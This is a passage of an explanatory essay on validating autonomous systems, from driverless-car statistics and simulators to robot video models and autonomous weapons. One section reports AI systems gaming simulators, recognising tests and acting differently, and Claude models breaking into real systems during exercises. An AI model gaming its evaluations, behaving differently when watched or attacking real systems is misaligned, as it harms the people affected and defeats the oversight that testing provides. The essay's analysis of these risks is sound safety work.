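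A researcher who helped to rework Kalra and Paddock's problem also concludes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence people could justify beforehand. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes one cautious method, which considers every starting belief that fits the available evidence and adopts the most pessimistic result. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this method to a car that stays in the same city while the seasons change. Counting the earlier driving reduces the new driving required, but somebody still has to judge how relevant the earlier driving is.

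### Failures too rare to find by testing

Some machines must meet a far stricter standard than cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this limit would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Human drivers averaging 25 miles per hour cause about one death every 3.7 million hours, so matching them is about 2,700 times less demanding.

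Butler and Finelli also examined several shortcuts, including fixing each fault as it is found and extrapolating from the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure on any one input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 repairs. But the faults that remain after each repair are rarer, and finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing.

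Another shortcut is to run several separately written programs and let them outvote a faulty one. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers may make similar mistakes, and testing for independence at such low failure rates would take the enormous amount of testing that the method was supposed to avoid.

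Simulation can shorten testing more than it could in 1993 because computers are faster. Running a million simulated copies at once would cut the wait from 1.1 million years to about one year, but the result would be only as good as the simulator's inputs. Butler and Finelli's argument means that testing alone cannot establish that such software is safe, though it does not imply that the software is unsafe. Engineers therefore also need evidence from the design, such as a backup simple enough to analyse completely.

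### Making danger common, then correcting for it

Dangerous situations are as rare in a simulation that faithfully copies real traffic as they are in a test drive. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe this rarity as a basic obstacle to making driverless cars safe. Engineers can get around it with importance sampling, in which they make dangerous situations much more frequent in the simulation than on the road, then give each resulting crash less weight to compensate.

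Suppose that another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and that the car being tested crashes in one of every 100 such cases. Its true crash rate is therefore one per million trips. Engineers could simulate ordinary traffic, or traffic in which another driver cuts in on every second trip.

| | Ordinary traffic | Test traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trips | 100 million | 20,000 |
| Trips with a sharp cut-in | 10,000 | 10,000 |
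| Crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated crashes per million trips | 1 | 1 |

The engineers weight each crash by the probability of the situation in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test traffic, here 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. The weights of the 100 crashes add up to 0.02, which, divided by 20,000 trips, gives a rate of one crash per million trips. Testing in ordinary traffic would take 5,000 times as many trips to get the same answer.

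Real traffic involves many vehicles, each of which can do something different at every moment, so it is harder to decide which dangers to multiply. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained an AI to make that choice, using simulated traffic based on records of real driving. The AI learned when a vehicle near the car under test should make a dangerous move, and how often, while all the other vehicles drove normally. An ordinary training method failed because the few informative moments were lost among the uneventful ones, so the researchers removed the uneventful ones, which made up 99.78% of the total in their basic highway scenario.

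In that scenario, the car under test crashed about once in 6.3 million runs of 400 metres in ordinary traffic, and about once in 310 in the AI's traffic. After weighting, the two methods gave the same crash rate within the precision of the experiment. The researchers also tested a real car, a Lincoln with open-source driving software, on two closed tracks. It responded to virtual vehicles, so it could crash into them without damage.

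| Test | Runs needed in ordinary traffic | Runs needed with the AI's traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | about 2,400 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

The table shows the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%. On the simulated highway, crashes became roughly 20,000 times as frequent, but the test became only 2,100 times as fast. The researchers needed more crashes to reach the same precision because the crashes had very different weights, and a few with large weights can make up most of the total.

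### Dangers that the weights cannot restore

The method is "unbiased", which means that the average over many repeated studies would be correct, but a single study can still mislead. In the cut-in example, suppose that the car also has an unsuspected fault that causes a crash on one in two million ordinary trips. The true rate is then 1.5 crashes per million trips. The test traffic includes only 10,000 trips without a cut-in, so there is a 99.5% chance that the fault never causes a crash and the engineers report a rate of about one per million. In the remaining 0.5% of studies, a single crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 100 per million. The company probably runs the study only once and gets an estimate that is too low.

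If the simulation omits a situation, even the average is wrong, and more runs do not help, as with ESA's parachute model for Schiaparelli. Feng and colleagues' method therefore requires test traffic that can produce every situation in which the car could crash. They define "unbiased" as agreement with their simulated ordinary traffic, not with real roads. Their study covered moving vehicles and the shape of the road but not, for example, the weather. The simulator must also reproduce the car's physics and sensor readings well enough, which weighting cannot ensure.

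More recent work tries to make the simulated traffic more realistic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, note that ordinary driving records contain too few crashes to show how often people make dangerous mistakes. They therefore give simulated drivers some chance, at each step, of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can lead to a red-light violation or a dangerous cut-in. They then adjust the error rates until the mix of simulated crashes resembles real crash statistics. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated vehicles directly. Both methods draw on dangers that people have already recorded, so they cannot be relied on to reproduce new ones, such as those that might arise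 if people learn to drive differently around driverless cars.

Liu and colleagues want independent testers to combine this simulation with something like a driving test, in which the car has to show particular skills in both easy and hard cases. One reason is that, in a study they cite, more than 90% of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a tester who looked only for unusual dangers could miss most of them. Nobody can test every speed and distance, so when the car passes one cut-in, the researchers assume that similar cut-ins are safe too, over a narrower range for harder cases. This assumption could be wrong for software that behaves erratically, which could pass the cases on either side of one that it fails.

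### What 271 million driverless miles show

A company can count real crashes after it releases a driverless car. Waymo has analysed the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
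| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first row amounts to 841 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's counts come from the reports it must file with NHTSA and include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Crashes are more common in dense neighbourhoods, so Waymo weights each part of a city by how much its cars drive there.

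Waymo also raises the human injury figure, because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, and the airbag comparison, which does not use the correction, also shows a reduction of 82%. Airbags also help to answer the objection that robotaxis often travel empty and so have fewer people on board to injure, since Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

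*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar result for injuries. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers used some judgement to remove duplicate reports and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. The second figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

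The average human driver is a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. Insurance data is a partial substitute. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years.

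Road conditions are harder to match. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that about half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's neighbourhood weights may not fully account for this difference. Waymo also doesn't adjust for the time of day. Crashes are more frequent late at night, so its cars could look worse than they are if they drive more at night than human drivers do.

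The comparison also does not cover Waymo's trouble on freeways, and a crash count leaves out other harms, such as the delay to an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout.

Waymo combines the results from all its software versions, so the 82% is an average over its past cars and doesn't measure the latest version separately. The total distance is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but Waymo says it is still too short for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes. The evidence is strong for injuries on city streets, because no known flaw in the comparison could easily explain such a large difference.

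### Releasing cars in stages

Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever tests a company ran before release. They recommended pilot studies, and regulations that officials would revise as evidence accumulated. In a staged release, a company starts with a few cars in a limited area and expands if the results are good. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS. By September 2026 it had more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

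Starting small limits the harm that a bad car can do before anyone notices. Suppose a new car has injury crashes at twice the rate of Waymo's human benchmark. Over five million miles, it would have about 38 instead of 19, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The company could then withdraw the car after about 19 extra injury crashes. Over 271 million miles, there would have been more than 1,000 extra injury crashes.

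Five million miles of testing would provide almost no evidence about a driverless car's death rate. A car that caused deaths at twice the rate of human drivers would still have a 90% chance of driving that far without killing anyone. Each expansion therefore relies on injuries to estimate the risk of deaths, and on performance in one place to predict performance in the next. But years of driving on city streets did not prepare Waymo's cars for closed freeway lanes.

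Somebody also has to approve the first stage before the car has any driverless record. Waymo relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they cover crashes that human drivers cause, and a driverless car may cause different ones.

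Passengers choose to take part while the evidence accumulates, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers in the first cities do not. These people bear much of the risk, while the company earns the revenue and later cities receive a better-tested car. Kalra and Paddock suggested that developers, insurers, governments and consumers share liability in pilot studies. That would spread the financial cost of a crash, but the people hurt would still bear the injuries.

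Delaying the release of driverless cars also harms people who never agreed to the delay, because human drivers go on injuring them. Waymo cites modelling by RAND, the research organisation that published Kalra and Paddock's work, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument for releasing a car that is already safer than human drivers, but at the start of a staged release nobody knows whether the car is safer.

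The compromise is easier to defend if people outside the company can see the results and stop the expansion. In the United States they can only partly do this. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. IIHS therefore could not calculate a crash rate for any of Waymo's competitors, and its president, David Harkey, warned that the current system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Requiring every company to report its driverless miles would fill the most basic gap in the data.

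## When a simulator can stand in for a real trial

Waymo's reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler supports its safety case only if the simulated cars moved and collided as real ones would have. No simulator copies the world completely, so engineers have to decide how closely theirs must match it. The University of York's *Using simulation*, guidance for robots that work beside people in factories, says this depends on what they want to find out. If the hazard is a worker standing next to an active welder, the simulator must track where the worker is and whether the welder is on. It must also update often enough, because a simulator that advances one second at a time can miss a collision that lasts a tenth of a second.

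Engineers can leave other details out of the simulation. To find out whether a dropped part could hit someone, for example, they can make the simulated robot let go at random moments. This avoids the elaborate physics needed to predict when an oily part will slip from the gripper.

The standard also depends on what the simulation replaces and what follows it. A simulator that is good enough for deciding whether to begin a supervised trial can still be a poor basis for letting a machine operate alone.

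### Virtual patients instead of animals

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, because their bodies cannot make it. Too little leaves their glucose high, which damages the body over the years. Too much can quickly push glucose dangerously low, because the brain needs a steady supply and stores only enough for a few minutes. An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump, and software sets the dose. The system has to work through the night, when the user is asleep and cannot correct it.

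Developers normally test such software on animals before trying it on people. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal tests. Three months later the agency allowed a human trial based on simulated tests alone, as Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009) report in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*.

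The simulator contains 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Each patient is represented by a set of values in the same equations, which describe how glucose moves from the stomach into the blood and tissues, and how insulin moves from under the skin to where it acts. The most important values describe how strongly a patient responds to insulin.

*In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) reports that the simulator's developers started with measurements of 204 people who had eaten a meal containing labelled glucose. The label let researchers work out how fast glucose entered and left the blood. From these results, the developers calculated the average of each value and how the values varied together, then drew new combinations at random.

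None of the 204 people had diabetes, because nobody had such detailed measurements for a large group of people who did. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) explains how the developers adapted the data. They replaced the body's own insulin with injected insulin and kept the variation between people, but changed some of the averages. For instance, they assumed that people with diabetes release more glucose into the blood between meals. They also made the virtual children more sensitive to insulin than the adults, and the adolescents less sensitive.

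The simulated glucose sensor was better supported by evidence. Kovatchev's team compared its errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients and found no significant difference.

According to the review *Diabetes Technology*, the simulator needs less than two seconds to simulate a day for one patient, so a day for all 300 virtual patients takes ten minutes at most. It also allows experiments that would be too dangerous to try on people. In one, the insulin pump failed and began to empty its full reservoir of 300 units at top speed. Glucose in a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin fell from 110 milligrams per decilitre to 70, the threshold for low glucose, in 37.5 minutes. In a patient with low sensitivity, the same fall took more than two hours.

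### Too few dangerous lows

When researchers tried automatic insulin control on people, low glucose was much more frequent than in the simulator, according to *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces*. One cause lay in the equation for how much glucose the tissues take up under the influence of insulin. In the 2008 version it was

uptake = (V₀ + V₁X) × G / (K + G)

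where *X* is the action of insulin, *G* is the amount of glucose in the tissues, and the other letters are constants for each patient. As *G* falls, the fraction on the right falls too, so uptake slows and the drop in glucose tends to level off. In real patients, insulin becomes more effective once glucose falls below a certain level. The developers therefore multiplied *V₁X* in the 2013 version by a factor that grows as glucose falls. They also added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

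As with Schiaparelli's parachute, the simulator lacked an effect that specialists already knew about, in this case the stronger effect of insulin at low glucose. Dalla Man and colleagues cite reports of it from 1999 and 2000, both with Kovatchev as first author.

Visentin compared both versions of the simulator with data from 24 people who ate dinner and breakfast on two hospital visits, which gave 96 glucose profiles. He gave all 100 virtual adults the same meals and insulin as the real person, then picked the virtual adult whose glucose profile best matched that person's.

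| | Real patients | 2008 simulator | 2013 simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mg/dl) | 156.9 | 155.9 | 157.3 |
| Episodes of high glucose | 72 | 61 | 67 |
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Share of time with low glucose | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |

The 2008 version matched average glucose almost exactly but produced only about half of the dangerous lows, even with 100 virtual adults to choose from for every profile. Anyone who checked only the averages would have missed this. The 2013 version came much closer on the number of lows but made them last too long. For a safety test, overstating lows is better than understating them, though it could lead developers to reject a good algorithm.

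Choosing the best of 100 virtual patients is a generous test, because it shows only that at least one of them resembles each real profile. Visentin acknowledges that this does not prove the underlying model correct. The same virtual patient could not match one person's dinner and breakfast, partly because the response to insulin changes during the day. The FDA had accepted both versions of the simulator only for a single meal. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) extended the simulator to a full day by adding daily variation in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*.

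The simulator still left out physical activity, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*. Exercise can lower glucose sharply, so this gap is serious for a device that people wear all day. Resalat and colleagues (2019), in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, used data from 20 patients to build another simulator that includes physical activity. Everyday mistakes are harder to model. Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, point out that the simulated trials they reviewed leave out dosing errors, other medicines and patients who do not follow their treatment.

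The FDA's decision still looks reasonable, because the simulator replaced only the animal trials. Testing a small group of animals would have shown little about how widely people differ, and the next step was a hospital trial in which staff regularly measured patients' blood glucose and could step in. In one early trial, patients had five episodes of low blood glucose at night under automatic control, compared with 23 under their usual treatment, so software developed with an imperfect simulator did help people. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that simulation was a prerequisite for clinical trials, not a substitute for them. Designers of a Mars lander cannot run a supervised trial like this, so they discover an error in the simulator during the landing.

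### What a car maker has to prove about its simulator

Regulators of driverless cars have to decide how much simulated driving should count towards approval. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, lets manufacturers of fully automated vehicles use a simulation toolchain, the linked programs that model the car, its sensors, the road and other traffic. Manufacturers must show that the toolchain is credible, and assessors consider five properties when judging this.

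| Property | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|
| Capability | What the toolchain can model, and the risks of relying on it |
| Accuracy | How closely its results match real measurements |
| Correctness | That its data and algorithms are sound |
| Usability | That the people who use it have the right training and experience |
| Fitness for purpose | That it suits the tests and the car's operational design domain |

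The manufacturer must also record the toolchain's assumptions, known limits and data origins, and the software version behind each result. These records matter because a company that updates its sensor model may no longer be able to rely on comparisons made using the old one.

Correctness and accuracy need different checks. Engineers might check correctness by halving the simulator's time step and seeing whether the results change. This can expose an error in the calculation, but a simulator that solves its equations perfectly can still model the brakes incorrectly. Engineers check accuracy by running the same manoeuvre with a real car and comparing the results.

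The acceptable error depends on the manoeuvre. Suppose a real car can slow by 8 metres per second every second and the simulated one by 8.5. From 50 km/h, the real car needs about 12.06 metres to stop and the simulated one about 11.35. This 0.7-metre difference does not matter if the simulated car stops two metres short of a pedestrian, but if it stops half a metre short, the real car would have hit the person. A single accuracy figure for the whole toolchain would not show this, so testers have to compare the error with the safety margin in each test.

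Simulation is only one part of the evidence. The approval authority also examines the car's safety concept and audits how the manufacturer manages safety, including whether the company would notice and correct its own mistakes. It has the car tested on a track and on public roads. Track tests show how the real hardware behaves in a few situations that engineers can stage safely. Road tests add ordinary traffic, but rarely a serious emergency. Simulation can cover thousands of variations, including crashes. After approval, the manufacturer has to report on how the car performs in service.

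WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules, takes a similar approach. Its Regulation 157, adopted in June 2020, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways. Manufacturers may use simulation, particularly for situations that are hard to create on a track or a road, but they must show that their simulation tools are valid for each situation and compare the results with physical tests. WP.29 scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a much broader regulation for automated driving. New UN regulations usually take effect about half a year after the vote, so the broader rules would apply from early 2027 at the earliest.

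These requirements are sensible, but manufacturers can compare the simulator with reality only where a real test is possible, and they need the simulator most where a real test would be too dangerous. Good agreement between simulated and real braking and lane changes is weak evidence that the simulated laser scanners would behave correctly with a person lying against the bumper, as in the Cruise collision. Engineers can stage part of that situation with a dummy and a stationary car, then check the sensor model separately, but they still have to argue that the parts remain accurate when combined. York's guidance adds that seeing no hazard during testing is not enough to demonstrate safety, so assessors also need to know which situations the tests covered.

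### Robots tested inside generated video

Household and factory robots increasingly run on learned models that accept instructions in ordinary language. Such a robot might have to handle almost any object, and building an accurate simulation of each one would take far too long. Soft objects and liquids are especially hard to simulate. Google DeepMind has tried replacing the hand-built simulator with a video model that learned from recordings how scenes change.

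*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator made by adapting DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 using recordings of robots. A test starts with a written instruction and one image from each of the robot's four cameras. The robot's policy, the learned software that turns images and instructions into movements, chooses the arms' next movement. Veo then generates the images that the cameras would record if the arms moved that way, and the policy uses those images to choose the movement after that.

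The researchers tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. They used 80 combinations of scenes and instructions, and some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in another language. Each attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The researchers then ran the same tests on real robots. Including later tests in altered scenes, they ran more than 1,600 real trials.

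In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. However, the predicted rates were too low, an error that correlation does not measure. If three policies succeed 60, 70 and 80% of the time in reality and a simulator predicts 30, 40 and 50%, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is 30 points too low. Engineers can use such a simulator to choose between policies, but not to judge whether the best one succeeds often enough.

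The team also used an image editor to change the starting scenes, then rebuilt those scenes with real objects. For the policy that had done best in familiar scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that adding toys to the table would affect success least, changing the background would affect it more, and having to pick up an unfamiliar object would affect it most. The correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86. To measure ranking errors, the researchers took, for each condition, the largest real difference in success between it and any condition that the simulator had ranked in the wrong order relative to it. These differences averaged six percentage points.

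The simulator was less useful for comparing policies on unfamiliar objects, because they all did similarly badly. But the videos suggested why the best policy failed. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, which was more familiar.

The video sometimes contained errors, particularly when there was contact with small objects. In one case, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Eight seconds is also too short for many household jobs, and the team had not yet kept all four camera views consistent for a minute or more.

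Generated video may be most valuable for finding dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. The researchers created scenes in which the danger depended on how the robot carried out an apparently harmless instruction. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close it. A real robot did the same in both cases when the researchers recreated the scenes with props.

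Those results prove that the policy can behave dangerously, but not how often it does. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) similarly argues that showing a system can succeed at a task does not establish how reliably it succeeds. Even a robot that completed 80 attempts without hurting anyone could still hurt someone as often as about once in every 27 attempts, at 95% confidence.

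The simulator's low success rates can hide dangers, even if they seem to err on the side of caution. A simulated robot that fails to pick up a knife cannot go on to hand it to somebody blade first. If the real robot is better at picking things up, it may reach dangerous situations that the simulated one never did.

### Learning the simulator's mistakes

A simulator that is accurate enough for testing finished machines may be unsafe for designing them. Engineers who pick the policy with the best simulated score tend to pick the one that the simulator overrates most. Suppose 1,000 policies all succeed 70% of the time in reality, and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount, typically five percentage points. The best simulated score will be about 86%, and the apparent improvement will be entirely simulator error.

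Training makes this worse, because the learning algorithm keeps adjusting the machine towards whatever earns a high score. In the 1990s the computer scientist Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design controllers for the equipment that stops an aircraft as it lands. Some controllers applied a force so large that the program could not store the number, and the simulator recorded it as zero. They received perfect scores for gentleness, although they would have wrecked a real aircraft.

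Even an ordinary flaw in a simulator can lead to a bad design. An engineer who adjusted an insulin algorithm in the 2008 diabetes simulator would have been drawn towards larger doses, because the simulator showed too few of the episodes of low blood sugar that such doses cause. A robot could also exploit a stranger flaw. In a video simulator where objects can appear from nowhere, it could learn movements that make the object it needs appear in its gripper.

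DeepMind's policies learned from demonstrations by people controlling real robots, so they could not have adapted to Veo's errors. The strong correlation in that study may therefore not hold if engineers train policies in the simulator or use it to choose among thousands of them.

Developers can make a simulator's flaws harder to exploit by randomly varying the simulated friction, weights and delays between runs, so that a trick that depends on one exact setting stops working. This does not help with a flaw present at every setting, but a second simulator, built separately and kept out of training, may expose it. The most reliable check is a new set of real trials after training ends. If engineers keep using the same real trials to choose the next version, they will gradually fit the machine to those trials too.

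### Recognising a test, or imagining one

Even a perfectly accurate simulator would be of little use if a machine behaved differently in tests. For years, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect an official emissions test, and reduced pollution only during the test. The company's engineers programmed that deliberately, but similar behaviour can also emerge unintentionally. The computer scientist Charles Ofria tested each mutant of his self-copying computer programs separately and removed the fast ones, to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Instead, they evolved to stop copying themselves when they received inputs that appeared only in the test, and copied themselves at full speed outside it.

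A capable AI model has many clues that it is being tested, including the wording of an instruction, a scene that is too tidy or an object that appears from nowhere. If it recognises a test and behaves more carefully, the test will understate the danger. Developers cannot solve this by running more tests of the same kind, because each will contain the same clues.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the exercises connected to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

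A mistaken belief may not fully explain such behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute investigated another case, in which a Claude model attacked a real software project during a test. When the institute replayed the situation and told the model that its target was real, the model attacked just as often. Newer models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is harder to know how much safer they would be in real use.

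All these cases involved software agents, so they do not show that robots or vehicles make the same mistakes. But the risk could grow as developers put similar models in physical machines and test them mainly in simulation. A robot whose model has handled thousands of simulated emergencies might treat a real one as another simulation and take a risk that would have been harmless in the simulator.

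Developers can make tests more like real use, for example by basing them on recordings from machines in service. They can also run the same scene with and without clues that it is a test, and compare what the model does. For a machine that nobody can correct in operation, a runtime monitor offers protection that does not depend on the model mistaking a test for real use. For example, a limit on a robot's speed near people applies whether its model treats them as real or simulated, provided the model cannot change the limit.

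## Weapons that select targets after contact is lost

A weapon is supposed to do harm, so its operating boundary has to cover what it may attack as well as where it may go. Unlike a Mars lander, it also faces soldiers who will jam its radio link, hide from its sensors and put out decoys. If the weapon keeps attacking after the link fails, only the limits that people set before launch still restrain it.

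### Why the link fails in war

A drone pilot usually watches live video from the drone and steers it by radio. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands with stronger noise on the same frequencies. Jamming works best near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from the pilot. Some Russian and Ukrainian units avoid jamming by flying drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable keeps a person in control, but its length limits how far the drone can fly.

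Incoming missiles often leave too little time for a person to intervene, even with a perfect link. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres per second may come over the horizon about 25 kilometres from a ship, which gives the crew less than a minute and a half to respond. A gun that can hit the missile only in its last two kilometres has under seven seconds to do so. Underwater weapons are out of radio contact, as the Autosub submarines were. Some torpedoes trail a guidance wire, but it can break.

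It makes sense for a delivery drone to land when it loses contact, but an enemy could easily defeat a weapon that aborted its mission whenever it lost contact, using only a jammer. Armed forces therefore want weapons that can continue without contact, and any fail-safe has to depend on something other than the link, such as a clock or a map.

### Mines and ship guns

Sea mines have selected targets without human control for more than a century. A contact mine explodes when a hull touches it, whoever owns the ship. The Hague Convention of 1907 requires drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. It also requires anchored mines that break loose and torpedoes that miss to become harmless.

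A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery can stay live. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. But nearly all of them may be live for most of the first month, and a live mine explodes whether a soldier or a child sets it off.

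Later sea mines were more selective. The American CAPTOR mine, from the Cold War, waited underwater until it detected the sound of a submarine and then released a homing torpedo. The mine was designed to ignore surface ships.

The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, since 1980. Once the crew switch it to automatic, it searches for fast objects heading for the ship, tracks them and fires. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses missile radars. A Phalanx on a nearby American frigate fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. In 1996 a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire while the aircraft was still within the gun's reach. (Both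 of its crew ejected safely.)

These weapons rely on five kinds of limit, each of which can fail in its own way.

| Limit set beforehand | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Allows attacks only on, say, submarines or radar transmitters | Something else gives off the same signal |
| Area | Confines the search to a chosen zone | Jamming upsets navigation, so the weapon misjudges its position |
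| Duration | Ends the search at a set time | Civilians arrive before then |
| Number of engagements | Caps how often the weapon can attack | The first attack is the mistake |
| Self-deactivation | Makes the weapon harmless afterwards | The mechanism is faulty |

A time limit is the hardest of these for an enemy to interfere with, because a clock needs no outside signal. An area limit is less reliable, since the jamming that cuts the radio link often blocks satellite navigation too.

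### Drones that finish the attack alone

In the simplest recent designs, a person still chooses the target. The pilot marks a vehicle in the video, and software follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. If jamming cuts the link 500 metres from the target, a drone flying at 25 metres per second flies the last 20 seconds without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that autonomous navigation of this kind raised the success rate of Ukrainian attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones used per hit falls from nearly seven to between one and two.

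Other drones search for a target themselves. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area for hours and dives at any radar transmitter that matches the targets it was programmed to attack. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported in 2021 that forces there had used weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2, which were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of these weapons had chosen and killed a person by itself.

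WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) describes the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. That description fits a drone whose pilot picked the target, although the pilot may have no control for the last few seconds. It matters whether the weapon loses contact after a person has chosen a particular vehicle or while it is still searching for one.

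### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews were in charge of their weapons and had working controls, but they had a minute or less to judge whether the computer had classified an object correctly.

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

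The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. They covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
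- The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting would probably have killed the crew.

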